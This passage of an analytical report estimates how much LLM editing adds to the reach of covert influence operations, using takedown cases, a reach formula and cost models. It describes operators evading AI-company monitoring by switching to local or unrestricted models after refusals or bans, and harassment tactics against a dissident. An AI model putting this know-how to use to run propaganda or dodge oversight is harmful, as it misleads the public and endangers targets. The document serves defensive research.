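The formula holds as long as (1 + g)(1 − r) is below 1. If V is 100, growth is 2% a week and the chance of removal is 10%, the account can expect about 1,220 views. If polish raises growth to 2.5% and lowers the chance of removal to 8%, the total is about 1,750, or 44% more. The first post gets 100 views either way, and the second, if the account survives, gets 102 or 102.5. These rates are invented, but they show how a gain too small to notice in one post can add up.

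The evidence that fluent accounts last longer is indirect. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied 734,173 mostly Chinese-language accounts on X that repeatedly posted the same texts as each other. The median account was active for about 1.8 days, compared with about ten months for other Chinese-language accounts. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 97% of the repetitive accounts and 22% of a sample of the other accounts.

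Some of that gap may be due to the repetition, which an LLM could hide by paraphrasing. Ichikawa and colleagues note that their method would miss AI-generated posts with varied wording. But the repetitive accounts had other suspicious features that rewording would not change. Their owners registered them in bulk, a median of 8.9 seconds apart, and most of their mentions were of one another. Political claims made up only 0.038% of their posts. Some accounts may have stopped posting because their owners had finished with them.

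For an account, surviving the first weeks probably matters most. Pierri et al. (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, found that new accounts in 2022 Twitter data were suspended significantly earlier than old ones, though they had to estimate each suspension date from the account's last appearance in the data. If the risk falls with age, an account that survives its early weeks because of better writing could benefit for much longer.

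One network of fluent accounts lasted for months without becoming popular. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described at least 686 accounts on X that used LLMs to reply to real users' posts about American elections. They posted more than 130,000 times between January and October 2024, or about 190 times each, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). Yet they generally had few followers, and Adnkronos' *Report, ‘X invaded for months by army of pro-Republican bots’* (2024) attributes much of their visibility to replying to popular posts.

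Other networks had more success. Fox8, a network of AI-run accounts, gained significant numbers of followers, according to *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, an article by researchers who studied it, republished by AM 920 The Answer. The article explains that the bots held realistic conversations with one another and with people, which led X's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire service with over 100 accounts that interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. Nothing it posted went viral, but its operator was aiming for long-term engagement. In both networks AI did much more than correct the language, so their results can't show what polishing alone would achieve.

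The best-documented follower growth happened without LLMs. Zhang, Lukito and colleagues studied four of the Internet Research Agency's most successful accounts in *Assembling the Networks and Audiences of Disinformation* (2021). The accounts went from about 100 followers to more than 100,000 in roughly two years, according to a university summary (Gambini, 2021, *Study finds legacy media boosted fake Russian Twitter accounts in 2016*).

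Zhang and colleagues found that retweets by strongly partisan users helped all four accounts grow. News outlets also boosted the two that posed as conservatives by embedding their tweets in articles, but not the two that posed as liberals. A journalist looking for an ordinary American's view would probably pass over a tweet in broken English, so fluency may have been necessary for that kind of growth. But fluency was not enough, since these four were the most retweeted English-language accounts among about 2,700.

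Operators can also acquire an established account instead of building one. No Bell used a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" that had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. Internet Research Agency staff bought batches of 1,000 followers for less than $20, according to The Political Quarterly, but the followers were bots, which made an account look popular without adding readers.

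Hiring an influencer gives an operator real readers immediately. In the earlier example, an account that began with 1,000 followers and survived a year would have about 3,600 with polish and 2,800 without. The influencer's followers would see the operator's story on the first day, and the influencer could supply the wording.

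## What the takedown reports record

Takedown reports let readers compare operations, because the same investigators describe many cases and usually rate each on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI's series covers Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Israeli operators over two and a half years.

### OpenAI's series

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), covered five of them. OpenAI concluded that all five had produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their human operators could have alone. It also concluded that its services had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences, and rated none of the five above Category Two.

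The claim about errors is plausible, but OpenAI published no error counts. The word "alone" also makes the baseline low by excluding free translators and paid editors.

OpenAI could not see what audience the five operations would have had without AI, so it based its conclusion about reach on how small their audiences were. This is still useful evidence because, unless AI help put readers off, the views it added can't exceed an operation's total views. An operation with very few readers therefore gained very few views from AI.

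The five operations also mixed AI text with human-written text, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters in the Michigan Public story. Doppelganger used the models to generate comments in five languages, translate and edit articles, and turn news stories into Facebook posts. Even if the operations had reached a large audience, it would therefore have been hard to attribute that reach to AI editing.

OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The table lists 16 cases from the series, with OpenAI's own ratings.

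| Operation and date of report | Origin | What AI did | Breakout category | Best evidence of audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar, May 2024 | Russia | Generated comments, debugged code | At most 2 | No substantial audience |
| Doppelganger, May 2024 | Russia | Generated comments; translated, edited and reworded articles | At most 2 | No substantial audience |
| Spamouflage, May 2024 | China | Generated posts | At most 2 | No substantial audience |
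| International Union of Virtual Media, May 2024 | Iran | Generated and translated articles | At most 2 | No substantial audience |
| Zero Zeno, May 2024 | Israel | Generated and edited articles and comments | At most 2 | No substantial audience |
| Stop News, October 2025 | Russia | Generated video scripts, translated them | 2 | About 255,000 YouTube views |
| Nine-emdash Line, October 2025 | China | Generated posts and comments | 2 | Little or no engagement |
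| Trolling Stone, February 2026 | Several countries | Generated comments and articles; translated and edited others | Low 4 | Articles in regional news outlets |
| No Bell, February 2026 | Probably Russia | Generated articles and posts | Low 4 | 53 articles under one invented name |
| Fish Food, February 2026 | Probably Russia | Generated posts, translated some | High 3 | One tweet with over 150,000 views |
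| "Cyber special operations", February 2026 | China | Edited internal reports | Not given | 108 views for the most-seen meme on one site |
| Data Center Bandwagon, June 2026 | Probably China | Generated comments and images, edited internal reports | Not given | Little engagement |
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | Probably China | Generated comments and cartoons, edited internal reports | 1 | Little or no engagement |
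| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Very likely Russia | Generated promotional posts | Low 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russia | Mostly wrote internal reports | 5 | Response from a member of the European Parliament |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Iran | Polished articles, generated pitches and comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Almost 100 published articles |

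### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The Chinese "cyber special operations" show what happened when a model refused to help. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
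- attacking her stance on immigration, partly through complaints from fake foreign residents
- blaming her for the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- stirring up anger about American tariffs
- posting favourable comments about Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five topics but not Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support.

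OpenAI found traces of the campaign online, none of which appeared to come from its models. A hashtag from the report had appeared a small number of times on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. By late November, no version of a video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. Most of the tweets had no likes, replies or reposts, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

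Some posts had probably been removed before OpenAI looked for them, because the user reported that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The removals would also help explain the small audience. The operators clearly had other ways to produce text and pictures, so ChatGPT's refusal did little to hinder them. But the campaign reached almost nobody, so there is no way to tell from it whether ChatGPT would have made its posts more popular.

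The user's other reports described a much larger effort. In one, the user claimed that 300 operators worked in their province alone. In another, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. The user had an incentive to make the work look good, and some of the shares may have come from the operation's own accounts.

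Operations that drew few views could still do harm, because many of their tactics were meant to silence one person rather than persuade a crowd. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, filed thousands of reports against his replies and created dozens of accounts that imitated his. In late November, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impostors. OpenAI could not confirm that the reports had caused the restriction. A formula that counts views cannot measure this kind of success, because harassment can work even if only its target sees it.

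### Chinese campaigns that generated comments

Nine-emdash Line is named partly after the nine-dash line, the boundary China draws around most of the South China Sea. Its operators used ChatGPT to write English posts about Vietnam's alleged damage to the sea's environment and about President Marcos of the Philippines. Some posts accused Marcos of drug use and came with a video that the Philippine government had denounced as fake. They also requested large batches of Cantonese comments attacking Hong Kong democracy activists such as Jimmy Lai.

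The operators also asked ChatGPT how to attract attention, including how to start a TikTok challenge around an existing hashtag about immigrants' stories. OpenAI later found the resulting post on TikTok. On X, one of the network's accounts criticised Hong Kong activists and another replied in their defence. Often, only the network's own accounts replied to or reposted its material.

Two campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) followed the same pattern. The operators of one, Data Center Bandwagon, probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Their posts linked to genuine news stories about a power grid operator's auctions. ChatGPT wrote the comments and drew comic strips based on a regional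 newspaper's reporting, but the grievance and the facts already existed.

The operators of Tech and Tariffs generated short comments and cartoons that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. They asked for material in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. OpenAI connected their accounts to a wider group on X that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. Accounts in that group had few or no followers, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone with a large audience repeated the claim.

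OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs in Category One and Nine-emdash Line in Category Two, mainly because Nine-emdash Line used several platforms. Neither attracted many real readers. Differences at the bottom of the scale can therefore depend more on where operators posted than on how many people saw the posts.

### Polishing reports for the boss

Operators in at least five of the 16 cases used AI for their own paperwork. This was already happening by mid-2025, when Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that Chinese propagandists had used ChatGPT to write performance reviews for their superiors. Another Chinese operation used it for marketing materials.

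A better-written status report changes none of the factors in the reach formula, because it doesn't add posts or followers, keep accounts online or encourage sharing. It saves the author time and might help a team win a larger budget, though none of these cases shows that happening. Using AI to edit the report also gives the AI company a description of the campaign in the operator's own words.

Dark Clark had the highest rating in the series. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports about the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform that they apparently controlled through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The center recruited people in Latin America who seem not to have known that they were working for Russians.

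*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by these employees. An AI detector would have found nothing unusual in this human work, and the operators' paperwork was a much better lead. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University said the operators had wanted a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

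The operators did use ChatGPT for a smaller amount of propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to Antoniuk, fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted at least some of the false claims. But the operation received its Category Five rating when a politician responded to the story about Peruvian schools, and OpenAI has not attributed that story's spread to AI editing, so the rating should not be read as a measure of what AI editing can achieve.

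### Efficiency or new ability

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that AI had given the Nine-emdash Line operators "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability". This referred to research they could also have done with a search engine, such as finding small forums and lists of common Tibetan names. The same report found that AI gave hackers no new abilities, but that finding was about malware. Neither finding shows whether AI helps someone write publishable English.

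OpenAI came closer to that question a year later, when it said AI had made "some of the workflows easier" for Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. The Jerusalem Post also reports OpenAI's view that AI gave operators greater scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability. Scale and efficiency mean doing the same work faster, while fluency and editorial ability could mean producing something the operators could not have produced themselves.

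Linvill thought the Russians had used AI as a shortcut but that it had done more for the Iranians, who would have struggled to produce such convincing articles a few years earlier. NPR does not report a test of his claim, and Alice Donovan's copied articles got past editors without an LLM.

Whether AI editing made the Iranian operators more efficient or gave them a new ability depends on what they would have done without it. It may have saved them an editor's fee, or given them help they could not safely have bought. OpenAI can see their drafts but not what other options they had.

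The influence-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 is a stronger candidate for a case in which AI gave an operator a new ability, though not by polishing text. OpenAI linked the service to an actor it had disrupted in 2024 and called A2Z. This suggests that losing access to one company's models doesn't necessarily put an operator out of business.

OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that its own AI tools had shortened investigations from weeks to days. If faster investigations lead platforms to remove posts earlier, they offset some of what operators gain from AI.

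### Whether polished operations reach more people

The table can't settle whether polishing or generation brings a larger audience. Sorted by what AI did to the published text, the 16 cases look like this:

| Use of AI in published text | Cases | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly generated | 8 | 1 to 4 |
| A substantial mixture | 5 | At most 2, up to 4 |
| Mostly polished | 1 (the Bogus Bylines articles) | 4 |
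| Little or none seen by OpenAI | 2 | 5, and one without a rating |

Sorting the cases takes judgement because the reports rarely give the share of text that AI generated or edited. Even so, only one case mostly involved polishing text, and No Bell reached the same category with articles that ChatGPT wrote from instructions.

If 40% of operations that used AI to polish content reached Category Four, against 20% of those that used it to generate content, researchers would need about 80 operations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has exposed 30 in total, and many of those used AI for both.

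Where the content appeared seems to separate the cases better, and the table is consistent with OpenAI's finding that operations do best when they get into real news outlets. But part of that pattern comes from the scale itself, since Category Four requires amplification by mainstream media. Page views from the news outlets would be a fairer test than the categories.

The way companies find operations may also distort the comparison. A request for translation, which OpenAI places in a "gray zone", looks less suspicious than a request for 50 insulting comments about a dissident. Suppose 100 operations use AI to generate text and another 100 use it to edit or translate existing text. If investigators caught 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, operations that generate text would make up 80% of the published cases but only half of the real total.

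The ten polished operations would not be a fair sample of the hundred either. Investigators would probably have caught them because they did something else conspicuous, as Bogus Bylines did when it generated batches of comments. A careful team that only corrects its own articles might have more or fewer readers than the operations in the table.

### One company's view

An AI company can see what users ask its models to do, but much less of what happens afterwards. The No Bell user also worked with Google's Gemini, and Meta supplied the lead that started OpenAI's investigation. Meta could see and remove the Facebook pages, and the news sites that published the articles could count their readers. Measuring the operation's reach properly would require records from the AI companies, Meta and the news sites.

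OpenAI relies largely on public follower, view and like counts. Likes are a poor substitute for views, since most people who read a post don't react to it. View counts may include views by bots and the operators themselves. An account that a platform has already suspended may show no counts, which makes an operation look smaller than it was.

Operators' own figures can overstate their reach, as the reports from Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines did. Internal documents are more useful for learning what operators tried to do than for estimating how many people noticed.

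OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells the services it is assessing. The subtitle of its May 2024 report included the phrase "no significant audience increase due to our services". OpenAI was also a target in the June 2026 report, where one campaign spread false claims about ChatGPT's security and the other opposed the data centres on which AI companies depend. It presented the campaigns as attempts to undermine American technological leadership. It also acknowledged that the data-centre campaign had exploited concerns Americans already held, and reported no sign of a shift in public opinion.

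A company that only wanted to play down the danger would have had little reason to publicise a Category Five case. Outsiders can also check the figures for public accounts while the posts remain online, but OpenAI's claims about prompts are harder to check because they can't read the conversations.

### What outsiders found

Journalists confirmed the school event and the political reaction in Dark Clark's account, but not that the operators' fake email caused the event. Extra, a Peruvian outlet cited by NPR, reported that a school had held an event about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

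Governments and other researchers have also corrected or extended OpenAI's findings. Work on Stop News by the French agency VIGINUM led OpenAI to lower its rating of the operation. VIGINUM also observed that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell sharply after Meta and OpenAI published reports about it. Publicity can therefore change how operators use AI, and later reports may describe behavior that earlier reports influenced.

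Outside experts sometimes give AI a larger role than the logs support. Jessica Brandt wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Burke Institute's posts had reached few people but that its AI-built infrastructure showed how such operations were advancing. OpenAI found that the operators had used ChatGPT only for isolated promotional posts. Another company's model could have written some of the website's articles, but many were copied.

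The largest audience figures come from research outside the AI companies. DFRLab's total for Storm-1516's campaigns against Armenia is far higher than any figure in OpenAI's table. But if the operators ran their own models, as Recorded Future believes the closely related CopyCop network does, no AI company has the prompts that would show what AI contributed.

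## A worked estimate of the added reach

Three invented operators, all campaigning against the Varenian port, illustrate the formula for reach. The first is a state unit whose professional writers write the target language like native speakers. The second is a team that writes its own comments in imperfect English. Its nearest real counterpart is the group of Russian speakers who promoted the International Burke Institute in English, though OpenAI found that they had ChatGPT write their comments. The third team has no speaker of the target language and already uses a free machine translator.

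Suppose each operator publishes 1,000 posts (N) to an audience of 100 potential views per post (A). A post gets half its possible views before removal (S = 0.5), and every ten direct views lead to one more through sharing (F = 0.1). Without an LLM, each operator gets

**1,000 × 100 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 55,000 views**

Real operators of these three kinds would start from different audiences. Giving them the same one isolates the effect of the writing help.

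### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Calculation | Views | Added views | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors raise F from 0.10 to 0.12 | 1,000 × 100 × 0.5 × 1.12 | 56,000 | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Posts survive longer, raising S from 0.50 to 0.55 | 1,000 × 100 × 0.55 × 1.1 | 60,500 | 5,500 | Assumed |
| Output doubles | 2,000 × 100 × 0.5 × 1.1 | 110,000 | 55,000 | Inferred from DCWeekly, where output rose by a measured 2.4 times |
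| Posts move to an account ten times larger | 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 1.1 | 550,000 | 495,000 | Assumed, but well within the measured spread of Fish Food's views |

The assumed rise in sharing has the least evidence behind it, because the experiments on language errors mostly measured trust. The low starting rate of sharing is realistic for a weak account, such as the one OpenAI found Stop News using on X. The assumed increase in survival is probably on the high side, since language errors seldom start an investigation.

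Raising N, A or S by 10% adds 5,500 views, while raising F by 10% adds only 500. N, A and S differ in how far they can rise. S can't exceed 1, so views would only double even if no posts were removed. Output (N) can grow further, as it did at DCWeekly. But views of the Fish Food tweets differed by a factor of about 2,600, so the estimate is most sensitive to the size of the account (A). For sharing alone to match the tenfold larger account, F would have to rise from 0.1 to 10.

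Better wording adds more reach when people already share the posts widely. In the 2016 Twitter data that Eady and colleagues studied, retweets accounted for 75–80% of exposures to Russian accounts by election day, which implies an F of 3 to 4. With F at 3, the operator starts from 200,000 views, and the same 20% rise in F adds 30,000 views, or 15%, compared with less than 2% before.

### The three operators compared

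For the state unit, proofreading changes nothing that readers would notice, so F and S stay the same. The second-language team gains on both. Its reach becomes

**1,000 × 100 × 0.55 × 1.12 = 61,600 views**

The third team already publishes readable text. If a smoother translation raises F to 0.11 and leaves the rest alone, it gets 55,500 views.

| Operator | Inputs that change | Views with better text | Uplift | Views if output also doubles |
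|---|---|---|---|---|
| State unit | None | 55,000 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Second-language team | F to 0.12, S to 0.55 | 61,600 | 0.12 | 123,200 |
| Team using free translation | F to 0.11 | 55,500 | 0.01 | 111,000 |

The second-language team could most plausibly double its output, because its members write slowly in English and an LLM could save them much of that time. The third team's translator already works in seconds, so a better one wouldn't give the team more to publish. The state unit could double its output by having a model paraphrase every post, but many of the extra views would come from the same followers.

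The third team would gain more if it wrote in a language that free translators handle badly, such as Icelandic. Its starting reach would probably be lower, because readers would struggle with the text.

The last column also assumes that the extra posts do as well as the first 1,000. Almost nobody shared CopyCop's rewritten articles, which is a reason to doubt this. If each extra post from the state unit had 10 potential views instead of 100, doubling the output would add 5,500 views, not 55,000.

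Simulations could replace some of these assumptions. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial social network with up to 100,000 simulated users and operators. A post can affect the results only after a simulated member of the public sees it. *IO Factory* compares each campaign with a matched run that has no operators. Estimating the uplift from polishing would require another run with operators who write without an LLM. That comparison would still measure changes in simulated opinions, and the outcome would depend on the rules chosen for the network's feed.

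### What the text costs

AI can also lower the cost of text without improving its quality. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, made an early estimate of the savings. Press reports on Russian "troll factories" suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and had quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Drawing values at random from these ranges, Musser estimated that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average. At the time, OpenAI charged $0.06 for 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) of GPT-4's output, or about a quarter of a cent for a short post.

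Musser assumed that a person would check every AI-written post, and that checking would be 2 to 10 times faster than writing. Using AI is then cheaper when

**(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L**

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster checking is than writing, IC is the model's cost per post, and p is the share of its posts that are usable. On average, AI broke even when about one post in four was usable. If three in four were usable, a campaign of 10 million tweets would save about $3 million, or more than two-thirds of its writing costs. Plausible savings ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

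Musser acknowledges that the model has weaknesses. The wages and quotas are almost all Russian, and the figures for checking speed come from programmers who used AI to complete code. The model also leaves out any gain in quality, and it assumes that AI writes the posts and a person checks them. An operator who uses AI only to edit or translate still pays someone to write the post, and so saves what an editor or translator would have charged.

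A 40-token post has roughly 30 words, so the 1,000 posts contain about 30,000 words. The translator's and editor's fees below are illustrative, because rates vary widely by language and country.

| Source of the text | Price per 1,000 words | Price for the 1,000 posts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | $100 | $3,000 | Assumed, at 10 cents a word |
| Professional editor | $30 | $900 | Assumed, at 3 cents a word |
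| Russian operator writing new posts | About $15 | $440 | Inferred from Musser's estimate |
| GPT-4 in 2023 | $0.08 | $2.40 | OpenAI's price at the time, for output only |
| Free machine translator | $0 | $0 | Known |

AI text has become cheaper since then. GPT-3.5 already cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4 when Musser was writing. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) cited an estimate that small models can cost as little as a thirtieth as much to run as larger ones. Olejnik also tested a model that comes with Google's Chrome browser and has no per-word charge.

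Further cuts in model prices hardly matter for the three operators. Polishing all 1,000 posts would have cost only a few dollars in 2023, so even a free model would save no more than that. Musser similarly found that none of the main estimates depended heavily on the model's price, because staff time made up most of the cost.

### When saved money buys readers

The same AI help gives an operator either better text or a saved fee, but not both. If the second-language team had been paying an editor, its posts were already clean, so the LLM adds nothing that readers would notice but saves almost $900. If we also assume that promotion costs $10 per 1,000 views, that money buys about 90,000 views, far more than the 6,600 that better text brought the same team when it had no editor.

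The third team saves no money, because its translator was free. The state unit pays its writers a salary, so it saves money only if it cuts staff. It gains readers only if it spends that money or the writers' time on something that attracts them, such as building up accounts. The unit may not want to cut staff. Musser speculates that an agency that rewards departments for their size could discourage them from adopting LLMs.

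Writing may also be a small part of the budget. Musser notes that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. If writing takes 20% of an operation's budget and AI saves two-thirds of that, the operation frees about 13% of its budget.

Spending the savings on more posts adds reach only if people read those posts. With cheaper writing, the Chinese unit behind the 50,000 posts in OpenAI's February 2026 report could have published more posts that few people noticed.

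### Replacing one model with another

The estimate of 61,600 views for the second-language team compares using ChatGPT with using no LLM. If OpenAI bans the team, the team can switch to the next-best model and lose only the difference in views between the two. Suppose a model on the team's own computer delivers 90% of ChatGPT's gain on each input, so that S is 0.545 and F is 0.118.

| After the ban | Views | Views lost |
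|---|---|---|
| Local model with 90% of the gain | 60,900 | 700 |
| Local model with half the gain | 58,300 | 3,300 |
| No LLM | 55,000 | 6,600 |

The team loses about 1% of its views to the ban in the first case and 5% in the second. Both shares are assumptions, but there is good evidence that local models can do this kind of work. Olejnik had four small models reply to 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight invented political characters. They wrote 11,520 replies and never refused. The replies scored about 4 out of 5 for matching their character, and the choice of character made more difference than the choice of model.

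One of the four models also did the scoring, and no human readers took part. The replies were short and in English, so the test is weak evidence about translation into smaller languages, where a local model might be a much worse substitute. But correcting a comment is probably easier than writing one in character, so the result should hold for the second-language team.

Other researchers have had similar results. Williams and colleagues used software designed for local use to run several models, including Llama 3, which scored best in their test. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) used a locally run Llama 3.1 as one of three models that wrote propaganda-style articles from one-line arguments.

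Some operators have already switched to models without the usual restrictions. Recorded Future linked CopyCop to two such versions of Llama 3, and Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the network's AI infrastructure. ChatGPT's refusal to help also did not stop the campaign against Takaichi.

Getting round a ban can also be cheap. Musser assumed that it takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, at an average cost of $6.84. If OpenAI caught the second-language team on 1% of its 1,000 requests, the team would lose about $68 in wages. In a plain-language summary for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Musser then worked, Musser suggests that a detection rate of about 1% might be enough to push operators to open models. Once an open model is nearly as good as the monitored one, monitoring can do little to raise costs. Musser's estimates of the most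 that monitoring could cost a campaign of 10 million tweets range from under $250,000 to $740,000.

An AI company can do much more damage by exposing an operation than by refusing to help it. If OpenAI's warning led platforms to remove the team's accounts sooner, and S fell by half to 0.275, the team would get

**1,000 × 100 × 0.275 × 1.12 = 30,800 views**

which is well below the 55,000 it would have had without any LLM. A ban that leads to no removals could even help the team. Its drafts would no longer pass through a company that investigates such operations, so its accounts might last longer. If that raised S from 0.545 to 0.56, the local model would bring it about 62,600 views, or 1,000 more than it had with ChatGPT.
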